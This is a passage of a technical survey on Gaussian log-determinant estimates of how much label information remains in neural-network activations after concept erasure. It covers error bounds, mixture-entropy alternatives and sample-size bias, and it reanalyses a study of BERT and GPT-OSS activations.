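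The calculation should use the same Q for every class. Multiplying the nonzero eigenvalues of each covariance matrix separately works when every class is flat in the same directions, as happens after LEACE if the original class covariances were invertible. It fails in the XOR pattern, where the total covariance is the identity but each class lies on its own diagonal line and has eigenvalues 2 and 0. There it gives J2 = ½ ln 1 − ½ ln 2 = −0.347, which is impossible because J2 is an average of KL divergences and cannot be negative.

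The correct value of J2 for XOR is infinite, although the label carries only 0.693 nats. If a class has zero variance in a direction where the other classes vary, the log-determinant of its covariance is minus infinity, and no choice of Q prevents this. The same happens in a finite sample whenever a class has no more examples than there are dimensions.

Another common remedy is to add a small constant λ, called a *ridge*, to every diagonal entry of every covariance matrix before taking determinants. Lyu and colleagues prove that this keeps their estimators finite for every positive λ, even when the sample covariance is singular. For the output of LEACE, each removed direction then has variance λ in the total covariance and in every class covariance, so its contributions to J2 cancel.

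However, the ridge also changes the directions that survive. In the example, λ = 0.1 lowers the estimate after LEACE from 0.255 to 0.239, and λ = 1 lowers it to 0.147. For XOR, the estimate depends almost entirely on λ, at 0.876 nats for λ = 0.1 and 1.96 nats for λ = 0.01. The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the activations, so the estimate is no longer invariant to changes of coordinates. Projecting onto the surviving subspace has neither drawback, so it is the better first step, and a ridge is best kept for covariances that are still close to singular afterward.

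### Neural population coding

The formulas are older than concept erasure. Neuroscientists used them to study how much the firing of a group of neurons reveals about a stimulus, such as an image or a direction of movement. The stimulus corresponds to the label, and the firing rates to the activation.

*A replica free evaluation of the neuronal population information* (Del Prete) models N independent neurons responding to a set of discrete stimuli. Each neuron's firing rate is Gaussian, with a mean that depends on the stimulus and a fixed variance σ². The information is the entropy of the firing rates minus their average entropy given the stimulus, as in the identity at the start of this section. If the mean rates are the same for every stimulus, the information is exactly zero, because in this model the firing-rate distributions for different stimuli can differ only in their means.

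Del Prete defends the Gaussian model on two grounds. Irregularities in real firing-rate distributions often come from small samples and should average out with more data, and the model permits an explicit formula. When the noise is large, the information in nats is approximately

½ Σᵢ vᵢ / σ²,

where vᵢ is the variance of neuron i's mean rate across stimuli. This is also what J1 becomes when the differences between the means are small relative to the noise, because log(1 + t) is close to t for small t.

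Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2013) give J1 in *The sign rule and beyond* as half the log-ratio of the determinant of the total covariance to that of the noise covariance. The noise covariance is the counterpart of a class covariance. They allow it to vary with the stimulus, but average it over stimuli for this measure, which discards the information that the covariance term would count. They derive the formula for a jointly Gaussian stimulus and response. A categorical label cannot be jointly Gaussian with anything, so applying the formula to class labels is already an approximation.

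They mainly studied how correlations between neurons affect the information. They prove that a population carries more information than it would with independent noise if the noise correlation of every pair of neurons has the opposite sign to the pair's signal correlation (the "sign rule"). The same effect appears in J1 for two equally likely classes with means (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the coordinates have variance 1 and correlation r within each class. Then J1 = ½ ln(1 + 2/(1 + r)), which is 0.549 nats at r = 0, 0.805 at r = −0.5 and 0.424 at r = 0.5. J1 therefore depends on the within-class covariance as well as the means, unless the means are equal.

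Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Approximations of Shannon Mutual Information for Discrete Variables*, work from divergences between pairs of classes. They prove that

I(X;Z) ≤ −Σ_k p_k log Σ_j p_j exp(−D(k‖j)),

where D(k‖j) is the KL divergence from class k to class j. For Gaussian classes, the divergences also have a closed form in the means and covariances, so an auditor can use the bound as an alternative to J2. For the surviving coordinate of the example it gives 0.457 nats, much looser than J2's 0.255. It has one advantage: it never exceeds the label entropy, because the inner sum always includes the class itself and is therefore at least p_k. J2 has no such ceiling.

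### Finding directions that means miss

Statisticians also encountered the weakness of mean-based methods in *dimension reduction*, the search for a few directions in X that carry all the information about an outcome. Li's sliced inverse regression (SIR), published in 1991, cuts the outcome into slices, computes the mean of the whitened X in each slice, and keeps the directions in which those means vary. If the slices are classes, these are exactly the directions that LEACE removes.

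*Sliced Inverse Moment Regression Using Weighted Chi-Squared Tests for Dimension Reduction* (2008) notes that SIR cannot recover a symmetric dependence. Suppose X is symmetric around zero and the outcome is X². X is then symmetric around zero within every slice, so every slice mean is zero even though X determines the outcome. The variance example has the same structure.

Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE) uses the covariance within each slice instead. Cook and Weisberg (1991) introduced it in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, their published comment on Li's paper. SAVE whitens X, subtracts each slice's covariance from the identity matrix, squares the result and averages over slices. It keeps the leading eigenvectors of that average as its directions.

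In the two-dimensional example, before LEACE is applied, SAVE gives coordinate one a score of 0.25 and coordinate two, which has equal class means, a score of 0.64. Coordinate one's score is positive because its variance within each class is only half its total variance. J2 reverses this ranking, giving coordinate one 0.347 nats and coordinate two 0.255 nats. SAVE and J2 use the same class covariances but weight the differences between them in different ways, so their rankings can disagree.

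Nenadic's *Information discriminant analysis* (2007) used J2 to choose features for a classifier. The method looks for a matrix T, with fewer rows than columns, that maximizes J2 for the shortened vector TX. Its predecessor, linear discriminant analysis, separates class means relative to a pooled covariance, so it cannot separate the classes once the means are equal. In the example, the best single feature under J2 is coordinate one before LEACE, and J2 still identifies coordinate two afterward. Das and Nenadic's *Approximate Information Discriminant Analysis* (2008) proposed a version that takes less computation. Loog and Duin had already extended linear discriminant analysis to unequal covariances in 2004, using the Chernoff distance between classes rather than mutual information.

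### Coding rates in concept erasure

Feature extraction makes label information large, and erasure makes it small, but both can use the same log-determinants. An example from 2023 is KRaM, the nonlinear eraser that the previous section mentioned as a rival method. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, start from the *coding rate*, the number of bits per vector needed to store n vectors with an error of at most ε:

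R = ½ log₂ |I + (d / nε²) VVᵀ|,

where V is the n × d matrix with one edited activation per row. Apart from a constant, this is the Gaussian entropy with a ridge of ε²/d added to the average of the products vvᵀ, which equals the covariance when the vectors have mean zero. The ridge is why the rate stays finite when the vectors occupy only part of the space.

KRaM also computes a version of the rate in which each entry of VVᵀ is multiplied by the similarity between the two corresponding labels. For categorical labels, the similarity is 1 within a class and 0 between classes. The matrix then splits into one block per class, and the rate becomes a sum of log-determinants, one per class.

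KRaM trains a neural network to edit the activations so that the sum of the class rates increases, while a penalty keeps the overall rate near its original value. Each class spreads out, but the whole set keeps roughly the same volume. J2 is the overall log-determinant minus the average of the class log-determinants, so raising the class terms while holding the overall term roughly fixed tends to lower J2. KRaM's objective does not match J2 exactly, because it does not weight the classes by p_k. It also does not subtract the class means, so it mixes differences in means with differences in covariance.

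The penalty is necessary. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues let the overall volume grow freely, members of the same class moved apart, but a nonlinear boundary could still separate the two classes. Shrinking the volume hid the label but also destroyed much of the other information in the activations.

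## When does the Gaussian formula give the wrong amount?

J2 uses Gaussian entropies for distributions that may not be Gaussian. This is why it gave 0.255 nats for the coordinate that survives LEACE, when the activation carries only 0.186 nats. The error, here 0.069 nats, has an exact formula, which in some cases also shows whether J2 is too high or too low.

### The error identity

For any distribution p, let g_p be the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. Define the *non-Gaussianity* of p as the KL divergence between them, N(p) = D(p‖g_p), which is zero only if p is itself Gaussian. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function of x, so its average depends only on the mean and covariance. The average of log g_p is therefore the same under p as under g_p, and the divergence reduces to a difference of entropies:

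N(p) = h(g_p) − h(p).

Using the Gaussian entropy in place of the true one therefore adds exactly N(p). J2 makes this replacement for the pooled activations and for every class:

J2 = [h(X) + N(X)] − Σ_k p_k [h(X|Z=k) + N_k],

where N(X) is the non-Gaussianity of the pooled activations and N_k is that of class k. The true entropies add up to I(X;Z), which leaves

J2 − I(X;Z) = N(X) − Σ_k p_k N_k.

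If every class is Gaussian, each N_k is zero, so J2 is an upper bound. In the example, the 0.069 nats are the non-Gaussianity of an equal mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian.

If the pooled activations are Gaussian and the classes are not, J2 is a lower bound on I(X;Z). Suppose X is a standard Gaussian and the label marks whether |X| exceeds 0.674, as it does half the time. The activation determines the label, so I(X;Z) is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The class variances are 0.143 and 1.857, which give a J2 of only 0.332 nats.

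If neither condition holds, the error can be positive, negative, or zero by accident. Non-Gaussianity that is unrelated to the label cancels. For example, a heavy-tailed coordinate that is independent of the label and the other coordinates adds the same amount to N(X) and to every N_k. A test that rejects normality therefore provides little information about the error in J2.

The Gaussian formula can overestimate label information, although papers on continuous variables often describe it as a lower bound. When each class is Gaussian, the formula overstates only h(X), which it adds, so the estimate is too high. *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* (2024) covers two continuous variables that are each Gaussian on their own. There the formula overstates only the joint entropy, which it subtracts, so the estimate is too low. In the paper's extreme example, one variable is standard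 Gaussian and the other is the same number with a random sign. Their correlation is zero, so the formula gives zero, although the true information is infinite.

### How large the error can get

J2 can overestimate I(X;Z) by any amount, but can underestimate it by at most the label entropy H(Z), because J2 is never negative and I(X;Z) never exceeds H(Z).

For ten independent coordinates, each with variance 1 in class A and 9 in class B, J2 is 2.55 nats, but the label carries at most 0.693. J2 adds up over independent coordinates, so three are enough to exceed that limit. The true information from all ten, by numerical integration, is 0.664 nats. The true information grows slowly because each new coordinate mostly repeats information about the label that the others already provide.

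Three-way parity, where the label is the product of three random signs, produces the opposite error. J2 is zero, but the true label information is 0.693 nats. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each coordinate gives the activations densities, which the identity needs. The pooled activations then form eight tight clusters and have a non-Gaussianity of 4.84 nats. Each class has the same covariance but only four of the clusters, and its non-Gaussianity is 5.54 nats. The pooled value is lower by 0.693 nats, which is the full amount J2 misses.

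The Gaussian formula can also give too low an amount for a one-dimensional activation without clusters. If one class follows a shifted exponential and the other its mirror image, J2 is also zero because the means and variances are equal, though a linear score could still rank the classes. Each class has a non-Gaussianity of 0.419 nats and the pool has 0.202, so the activation carries the difference, 0.217 nats, about the label.

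### Small differences between Gaussian classes

If the classes are Gaussian and differ little, J2 is nearly right. Suppose the means match, so that Σ = Σ_W, and write

M_k = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ_k − Σ) Σ^(−1/2)

for the relative deviation of class k from the total covariance. These deviations average to zero over the classes. The log-determinant expands as

log|Σ_k| = log|Σ| + tr M_k − ½ tr M_k² + …

The linear terms cancel in the average, and J2 becomes

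J2 ≈ ¼ Σ_k p_k tr(M_k²) = ¼ Σ_k p_k tr[(Σ⁻¹(Σ_k − Σ))²].

The true information has the same leading term, for the following reasons:

1. Let y be the centred, whitened activation. The density of class k divided by the density of the overall Gaussian is 1 + r_k, where r_k ≈ ½(yᵀM_k y − tr M_k).
2. The r_k average to zero over the classes, to first order. The pooled density therefore equals the overall Gaussian density to first order.
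3. When the ratio of two densities is 1 + r with r small, the KL divergence between them is about half the average of r².
4. For a standard Gaussian y, the variance of yᵀMy is 2 tr M². The average of r_k² is thus ½ tr M_k², and each class contributes ¼ tr M_k².

The pool departs from a Gaussian only at second order in M, so N(X) is of fourth order while J2 itself is of second order. For two equally likely classes in one dimension, the error shrinks as follows (in nats):

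| Variance ratio | Leading term | True information | J2 | Excess of J2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.112 | 20% |
| 9 | 0.160 | 0.186 | 0.255 | 37% |

J2 is accurate only when the total difference between the classes, over all directions, is small. With a variance ratio of 1.1, J2 practically equals the true information in a single direction. Over all 768 BERT directions, J2 is 0.436 nats, but the true information is about 0.31 (treating the log-odds as Gaussian, which is accurate for a sum of 768 terms). J2 is therefore about 40% too high, a larger error than it makes for a variance ratio of 9 in one direction.

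Del Prete's large-noise formula, for classes that differ in their means, comes from a similar expansion and also holds only when the number of neurons is small relative to the amount of noise.

### Alternatives that keep the Gaussian fit

Several other estimates use the same class means and covariances and correct part of the error. The table shows their values for three examples, computed from exact means and covariances to avoid sampling error. All values are in nats.

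| | One coordinate, variances 1 and 9 | Ten such coordinates | Three-way parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True information | 0.186 | 0.664 | 0.693 |
| J2 | 0.255 | 2.55 | 0 |
| Sampling from the fitted mixture | 0.186 | 0.664 | 0 |
| Pairwise bounds (lower, upper) | 0.120, 0.457 | 0.618, 0.692 | 0, 0 |
| Gaussian classifier on held-out data | 0.186 | 0.664 | 0 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.143 | 1.43 | 0 |

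None of them detects parity, because the two classes have identical means and covariances and so receive identical Gaussians.

### Sampling from the fitted mixture

When the classes are Gaussian, J2 goes wrong only by treating the pool as a single Gaussian. The pool is really a mixture of the class Gaussians, and simulation can estimate the information in that mixture:

1. Fit a Gaussian density g_k to each class.
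2. Draw points from every g_k, in numbers proportional to p_k.
3. For each point x drawn from g_k, compute ln[g_k(x) / Σ_j p_j g_j(x)], and average the results.

The sum in the denominator is at least p_k g_k(x), so no term exceeds −ln p_k and the average never exceeds H(Z). In the one-coordinate example, the terms have a standard deviation of about 0.45 nats, so the standard error is 0.01 nats with 2,000 draws and 0.0014 nats with 100,000.

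Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, object that sampling takes a lot of computation because it requires each draw's density under every component. This matters most in optimization, where each parameter change requires a new estimate. An audit of an erased representation needs only one estimate, for perhaps 2 or 18 classes, so the objection matters little there.

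The guarantee applies only to the fitted mixture. If the real classes are not Gaussian, the result can be too high or too low, as with J2, though it never exceeds H(Z). Fitting several Gaussians to each class can help. *Bounds on mutual information of mixture data for classification tasks* (2021) treats classes that are themselves mixtures and checks its bounds against sampling on two classes of 100 two-dimensional Gaussians each, spread along the class boundary. In the noisy parity example, sampling with four narrow Gaussians per class would recover the full 0.693 nats. The auditor would first have to find the clusters, which is hard in hundreds of dimensions.

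### Bounds from pairwise distances

Kolchinsky and Tracey avoid sampling by working with distances between pairs of classes. Their family of estimates has the same form as the bound by Huang and Zhang,

−Σ_k p_k ln Σ_j p_j exp(−D(k‖j)),

but D can be any measure of difference that is never negative and is zero for identical distributions. Setting every distance to zero gives 0, and setting the distances between different classes to infinity gives H(Z). All other choices fall between these limits, so the error is never more than H(Z).

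The KL divergence gives an upper bound on I(X;Z). The Chernoff divergence, −ln ∫ g_k^α g_j^(1−α) dx with α between 0 and 1, gives a lower bound. At α = ½ it is called the Bhattacharyya distance, and for Gaussian classes with equal means it is

½ ln( |½(Σ_k + Σ_j)| / √(|Σ_k| |Σ_j|) ).

For two equally likely classes, ½(Σ_A + Σ_B) is the pooled covariance Σ_W, so this distance is exactly J2. Substituting it into the formula gives a floor that needs no further computation:

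I(X;Z) ≥ ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−J2)).

With Gaussian classes and matched means, the true label information therefore lies between this floor and the smaller of J2 and ln 2. The ten-coordinate J2 of 2.55 is too large to be the amount, since it exceeds ln 2, but it implies that the activation carries at least 0.618 of the possible 0.693 nats.

The pairwise lower and upper bounds nearly meet when every pair of classes is either almost identical or far apart, and they are loosest in between. For the XOR pattern, where J2 is infinite, both bounds give the correct ln 2. In one of their tests, Kolchinsky and Tracey mixed 100 ten-dimensional Gaussians with random covariances. The bounds were very accurate when the covariances differed strongly and looser when they were similar.

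The journal version of Kolchinsky and Tracey's paper has a mistake in its section on mutual information, so anyone implementing the bounds should use the corrected version. They also warn that most sources misprint the formula for the Chernoff divergence between Gaussians.

Huang and Zhang suggest replacing the two bounds with a single estimate, which uses the same formula but divides every KL divergence by e. They developed it for large neural populations, and it works better with more coordinates. It gives 0.255 nats for one coordinate, no better than J2, but 0.650 for ten, close to the true 0.664.

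*On the Entropy of General Mixture Distributions* (2026) surveys further bounds on mixture entropy. Moshksar and Khandani derived upper and lower bounds for Gaussian mixtures that can be made as tight as desired. Melbourne and colleagues bounded how much a mixture's entropy exceeds the average entropy of its components. When the components are the classes, this excess is I(X;Z). Their bound uses the total variation distance. For two equally likely classes, this distance is twice the amount by which the best classifier's accuracy exceeds chance, and the information is at most the distance times ln 2, or 0.336 nats in the one-coordinate example. The distance has no closed form for Gaussians with different covariances, so this bound requires simulation too.

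### A Gaussian classifier on held-out data

The fitted Gaussians can also serve as a classifier, a method called quadratic discriminant analysis. Bayes' rule gives the label probabilities q(k|x) = p_k g_k(x) / Σ_j p_j g_j(x). The information estimate is H(Z) minus the classifier's cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln q(z|x) over labelled examples not used in the fit.

The expected cross-entropy equals H(Z|X) plus the average KL divergence from the true label probabilities to q. That divergence is never negative, so the estimate is at most I(X;Z) in expectation, whatever the shape of the classes. In more than one dimension, no other row of the table has a guarantee that holds for non-Gaussian classes. On a finite held-out set, the estimate can still exceed I(X;Z) by chance. It can be negative if the classifier assigns high probability to wrong labels.

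In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) used this estimate to find which coordinates of a word representation encode grammatical properties such as tense and number. They tested multilingual BERT and fastText, an older system that gives each word a fixed vector, on 36 languages. The Gaussian was convenient because deleting rows and columns from the fitted covariance matrix gives the fit for the remaining coordinates. With neural probes, a greedy search for the 50 best of BERT's 768 coordinates would have required training about 38,400 networks per property. They found that roughly 35 coordinates were enough for BERT and 10 for fastText.

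Their Latin results show why they preferred information to accuracy. The probe's accuracy, averaged over properties, was slightly over 65%, but always guessing the most common value was also right 65% of the time. The information estimate was close to zero.

When Torroba Hennigen and colleagues added coordinates to their Gaussian probe, the information estimates eventually fell, although true information cannot fall when a coordinate is added. They attributed the drop to the Gaussian assumption, and found a pair of fastText coordinates that carry information about Portuguese number but do not look jointly Gaussian, which the probe had not selected. They therefore reported the highest estimate that any subset achieved. This is reasonable, but a maximum over many estimates from the same held-out data is biased upward, which weakens the guarantee a little.

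The probes in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), which do not model the distribution of the activations, vastly outperformed the Gaussian probe as the number of coordinates grew. A low held-out estimate of label information from a Gaussian classifier in hundreds of dimensions is therefore weak evidence that the activations no longer contain that information.

Sampling from the fitted mixture estimates how well the classifier would do if the activations really came from the fitted Gaussians, and the held-out value measures how well it does on the real ones. If the held-out value is much lower, the fit describes the activations badly, either because the classes are not Gaussian or because there were too few examples to estimate the covariances. If the classes are not Gaussian, a logistic regression on the coordinates and their products may give a tighter bound, because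 its boundaries are also quadratic but are chosen to minimize cross-entropy directly.

### Gaussian copulas

A few extreme values can dominate a covariance, and single coordinates of real activations are often far from Gaussian. Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016), in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*, address both problems with ranks. For each coordinate, they rank all n values together regardless of label, divide each rank by n + 1, and apply the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. The pooled coordinate is then standard Gaussian by construction. The mapping preserves order, so it leaves the information unchanged. It also preserves the *copula*, the part of a joint distribution that does not depend on the distributions of the individual coordinates. They then compute J2 from the transformed values.

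In one dimension, N(X) is now zero, so by the error identity the estimate is a lower bound for any class distributions. For example, classes with variances 1 and 9 have variances 0.339 and 1.661 after the transformation, and the estimate is 0.143 nats, while the true value is 0.186 nats.

Ince and colleagues extend the lower-bound claim to responses with several coordinates by transforming each coordinate separately. The argument fails in this case because coordinates that are individually Gaussian need not be jointly Gaussian. In the ten-coordinate example, the transformed coordinates are uncorrelated both within each class and in the pooled data, so the estimate is ten times 0.143, or 1.43 nats. This is more than twice the label entropy, and even five coordinates give an estimate above the label entropy. Transforming each coordinate separately also bends the flat subspace that LEACE leaves,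 so an auditor should first project onto the remaining directions.

The copula estimate is attractive mainly because it is robust. In their brain-recording data, Ince and colleagues replaced 5% of the trials with noise five times as variable as the signal. A t-test then detected half as many of the true effects as a test based on the copula estimate. On clean data, the t-test was slightly more sensitive.

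The method can miss dependence between two continuous variables. If y is |x| plus noise and x is a standard Gaussian, the copula estimate is zero however small the noise. With class labels, the method can still detect differences in spread, because each class has its own covariance. Ince and colleagues expect the method to be reliable for about 5 to 10 dimensions with hundreds of trials. Beyond that, they say, the difficulty is estimating the covariance matrices.

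## How many samples does a covariance-based estimate need?

Every value of J2 so far came from exact means and covariances, but an auditor has only a sample. In high dimensions, the sampling error can be many times larger than the label entropy. For example, with 12,000 activations of 768 coordinates, 6,000 from each of two classes with the same Gaussian distribution, the true information is zero, but J2 computed from the sample is about 13 nats.

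### Why sample log-determinants are too low

The sample variance of one coordinate, with the usual division by n − 1, is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average. The logarithm is concave, so an underestimate of the variance lowers it more than an equal overestimate raises it. With ten Gaussian examples, the log of the sample variance averages 0.115 below the log of the true variance.

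Having many coordinates adds another source of error. Suppose the true variance is 1 in all 768 directions. The eigenvalues of a sample covariance from 6,000 examples then range from about 0.41 to 1.84. They still average 1, but their logarithms average −0.067 and sum to −51.5 over the 768 directions.

For Gaussian data, the average error has an exact formula. S denotes the sample covariance, and m = n − 1 is its degrees of freedom.

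1. The determinant of S is a product of d residual variances, one for each coordinate after a linear prediction from the coordinates before it.
2. Predicting coordinate k uses up k − 1 degrees of freedom. Its residual sum of squares, divided by the true residual variance, therefore follows a chi-squared distribution with m − k + 1 degrees of freedom.
3. The logarithm of a chi-squared variable with j degrees of freedom averages ψ(j/2) + ln 2, where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function.

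Adding the d terms gives

E[log|S|] − log|Σ| = Σ_{k=1}^{d} [ψ((m − k + 1)/2) − ln(m/2)].

*Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix* (Cai, Liang and Zhou, 2013) builds its estimator on this formula. The true covariance Σ does not appear on the right-hand side, so an auditor can calculate the bias without knowing Σ. Each term is close to ln(1 − k/m), which is about −k/m when m is much larger than d, so the sum is about −d(d + 1)/(2n).

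### From log-determinants to J2

J2 adds half of the total log-determinant, estimated from all n examples, and subtracts half of the class log-determinants, each estimated from only n_k. The class terms are further below their true values, so the difference comes out too high. If the classes have the same distribution, the bias is

½ [ −d(d+1)/(2n) + Σ_k p_k d(d+1)/(2n_k) ] = (K − 1) d(d+1)/(4n),

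because n_k = p_k n makes every class contribute the same amount, whatever its size.

J1 has a much smaller bias, about (K − 1)d/(2n). Both formulas come from counting parameters. When the classes have the same distribution, each unnecessary parameter adds about 1/(2n) nats of bias. Separate means add (K − 1)d parameters, and separate covariances add (K − 1)d(d+1)/2. If the auditor divides by n_k instead of n_k − 1 in the class covariances, and by n in the total covariance, J2 also has J1's bias.

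For two balanced classes and 12,000 examples in total, the biases are as follows (in nats). The J2 column uses the digamma formula.

| Dimensions d | Bias of J1 | Bias of J2 | Examples needed for a J2 bias of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 2,750 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.053 | 63,750 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.21 | 252,500 |
| 200 | 0.008 | 0.85 | about 1 million |
| 768 | 0.033 | 13.2 | about 14.8 million |

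In the bottom row, the simple formula gives 12.3 nats and the exact one gives 13.2, but the maximum possible value is 0.693. J1 is off by only 0.033, but it no longer measures anything of interest once the means are matched.

Statisticians know this bias from the likelihood-ratio test for equal covariances, whose statistic is 2n times the covariance term. In the classical theory, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with (K − 1)d(d+1)/2 degrees of freedom if the covariances are equal. The mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so dividing by 2n gives the bias above. *Central Limit Theorems for Classical Likelihood Ratio Tests for High-Dimensional Normal Distributions* (2013) shows in simulations that the statistic's true distribution moves away from the chi-squared distribution as d grows.

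Even a small gap between the chi-squared approximation and the exact digamma formula matters for a test. *Corrections to LRT on Large Dimensional Covariance Matrix by RMT* (2009) simulated two classes with 40 coordinates, equal covariances and samples of 800 and 400. A test that should have rejected equality 5% of the time did so 21.2% of the time. For these sample sizes, the chi-squared approximation predicts an average covariance term of 0.342 nats, and the digamma formula gives 0.357. The difference of 0.015 nats is nearly one standard deviation of the statistic (0.017 nats), which accounts for the excess rejections.

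### Classes smaller than the dimension

A sample covariance from n_k examples has rank at most n_k − 1, because subtracting the sample mean removes one degree of freedom, so it is singular unless n_k exceeds the dimension d. In 768 dimensions, J2 is finite only if every class has at least 769 examples, so the rarest class determines how much data is needed. For a skewed label such as part of speech, a corpus of hundreds of thousands of words can still have too few interjections.

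Just above the limit, J2 is finite but useless. With 769 examples in each of two identical classes, its average is about 270 nats.

Lyu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed dimension d, their Gaussian estimators converge to the true values as the sample size n grows. Cai and colleagues let d grow too, and prove that no method can estimate a single log-determinant consistently unless d/n goes to zero, because the worst-case mean squared error is at least 2d/n. When d exceeds n, this limit remains even if the covariance is known to be a multiple of the identity matrix.

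### A case with 100 sentences per class

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, asked whether networks keep concepts apart internally, first in image classifiers and then in two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large. For the language models they averaged the final-layer activations over each sentence and compared three pairs of classes, with 100 sentences per class:

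- definitions from computer science and lines from Shakespeare;
- sentences on information security and on the theory of computation;
- hateful and non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US election.

They projected the activations onto the 50 principal components with the most variance and fitted a Gaussian to each class. They then used two measures of the difference between the class covariances. The first is a normalized Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the entries of the two matrices, divided by the average size of the matrices. They tested this measure by shuffling the labels 1,000 times. The second is the share of a symmetric Gaussian KL divergence that comes from the covariances rather than the means.

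| Pair | Frobenius norm (GPT-OSS / BERT) | p-value | Covariance share of the KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.238 / 1.267 | below 0.001 in both | 43% / 40% |
| Security and theory of computation | 1.268 / 1.195 | below 0.001 in both | 44% / 47% |
| Hateful and non-hateful tweets | 0.416 / 0.492 | 0.025 / 0.130 | 93–94% |

Adding a prompt that asked for a classification did not separate the tweets. The norm fell to 0.389 (p = 0.058) in GPT-OSS and 0.483 (p = 0.165) in BERT. Ponde and colleagues conclude that neither the location nor the shape of the distributions is a reliable signal of hate speech.

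The shuffling test supports that conclusion, since only one of the four tests on the tweets gives a p-value below 0.05. But it covers only the Frobenius norm, and the KL shares have no such baseline. With 100 sentences in 50 dimensions, sampling error can be large. J2 would average 4.4 nats here even if the two classes had identical distributions.

The expected KL share for identical Gaussian classes follows from one fact about sample covariances: the inverse of S is on average m/(m − d − 1) times the inverse of Σ, which here is 99/48, or about 2.06. (*Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* derives the bias that the same inflation causes in a neuroscience measure of mean separation.) Averaged over its two directions, the KL divergence has two parts:

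- The covariance part is ¼[tr(S_B⁻¹S_A) + tr(S_A⁻¹S_B) − 2d]. For identical classes it averages ¼(2 × 50 × 2.06 − 100) = 26.6 nats.
- The mean part is ¼δᵀ(S_A⁻¹ + S_B⁻¹)δ, where δ is the difference between the sample means. For identical classes it averages 1.03 nats.

Sampling error alone therefore gives a covariance share of about 96%. Two classes with no difference at all would produce a share like the 93–94% for the tweets. Ponde and colleagues take that share as confirmation that the means contribute essentially nothing. This is a fair reading, but the share is not evidence that the covariances contribute anything.

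For the academic pairs, Ponde and colleagues interpret the rising covariance share to mean that the shape of the distribution accounts for more of the difference between classes as their means get closer. Sampling error is a simpler explanation. It gives the covariance part a floor of about 26.6 nats regardless of the means, so the covariance share rises whenever the mean part falls. Even if the true covariances were equal, the share would reach 43% with class means nearly six within-class standard deviations apart, which is plausible for computer science and Shakespeare.

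The covariances of the academic pairs probably differ, because their Frobenius norms are about three times those of the tweets. The p-values make this look more certain than it is. Each shuffled group contains members of both classes, so unless each class is first centred on its own mean, the group's covariance includes the spread between the class means. This makes the matrices larger and the normalized difference between them smaller, so the difference between two classes could exceed the shuffled values even if their covariances were equal.

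The norm is also hard to interpret without knowing its value for identical classes. *Two sample tests for high-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012) notes that the squared norm of a sample covariance is a poor estimate of the true one in high dimensions. With 100 examples per class, two identical classes with equal variance in all 50 directions would have a normalized difference of about 0.82. The difference is smaller when a few directions hold most of the variance, as is usual with principal components. Ponde and colleagues call their findings indicative rather than conclusive, and list the 100 examples per class among the limitations.

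### Subtracting the bias analytically

The digamma formula gives the bias of every log-determinant, so an auditor can subtract it. This works well in the 768-dimensional example because the 13.2 nats are almost all bias. Each class log-determinant has a standard deviation of 0.52 nats, but the total and class terms use the same examples, so most of the noise cancels, and J2 has a standard deviation of only 0.034 nats when the classes are identical.

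Neuroscientists also need such corrections. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* describes software for brain recordings, and its "Gaussian Method" is the same as J2. Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, developed a bias correction for estimates of how several brain regions share information. They believed nobody had addressed bias in this area before.

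The correction assumes Gaussian data. In general, the leading term in the bias of log|S| is −(E[‖y‖⁴] − d)/(2n), where ‖y‖ is the length of the centred, whitened activation. For a Gaussian, E[‖y‖⁴] is d(d + 2), which gives the earlier formula. Heavier tails increase E[‖y‖⁴]. If the activations in the example had a multivariate Student t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, the leading term of the bias of J2 would be 16.4 nats instead of 12.3. The Gaussian correction would leave about 4 nats of bias, six times the label entropy. *Likelihood ratio tests under model misspecification in high dimensions* (2022) studies the equal-covariance test for non-Gaussian data, but requires finite moments of slightly higher than fourth order.

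### Shrinkage and added noise

Shrinkage replaces each class covariance with (1 − α) times itself plus α times the pooled covariance, which keeps the estimate finite even for small classes. But when the class covariances differ little, J2 is proportional to their squared deviations from the pooled covariance, so shrinkage multiplies it by (1 − α)², whether the differences are real or spurious. With α = ½, the 12.3 nats become about 3.1, and a true difference worth 0.1 nats becomes 0.025.

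A ridge has the same weakness. If every direction has variance 1, adding λ to the diagonal of the covariance multiplies both the bias and a small true difference by 1/(1 + λ)². A ridge helps only when the variances are unequal and the label information is in the high-variance directions, because it shrinks the contribution of the low-variance directions more.

In *Understanding Neural Networks with Logarithm Determinant Entropy Estimator*, Zhouyin and Liu (2021) use added noise to measure information in network layers. They compute ½ log|I + βΣ| and choose the scale β by hand. In their test on Gaussian variables with known dependence, the estimate followed the trend of the true information but was not zero for independent variables. The estimate is therefore better suited to comparing layers than to deciding whether an eraser has worked.

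### Projecting to fewer dimensions

Because the bias grows with d², keeping 50 of 768 directions lowers it from 13.2 nats to 0.053. However, the result then covers only those directions, and the full activation may carry more information. Principal components are the usual choice. They are the directions with the most variance, but the class covariances may not differ there.

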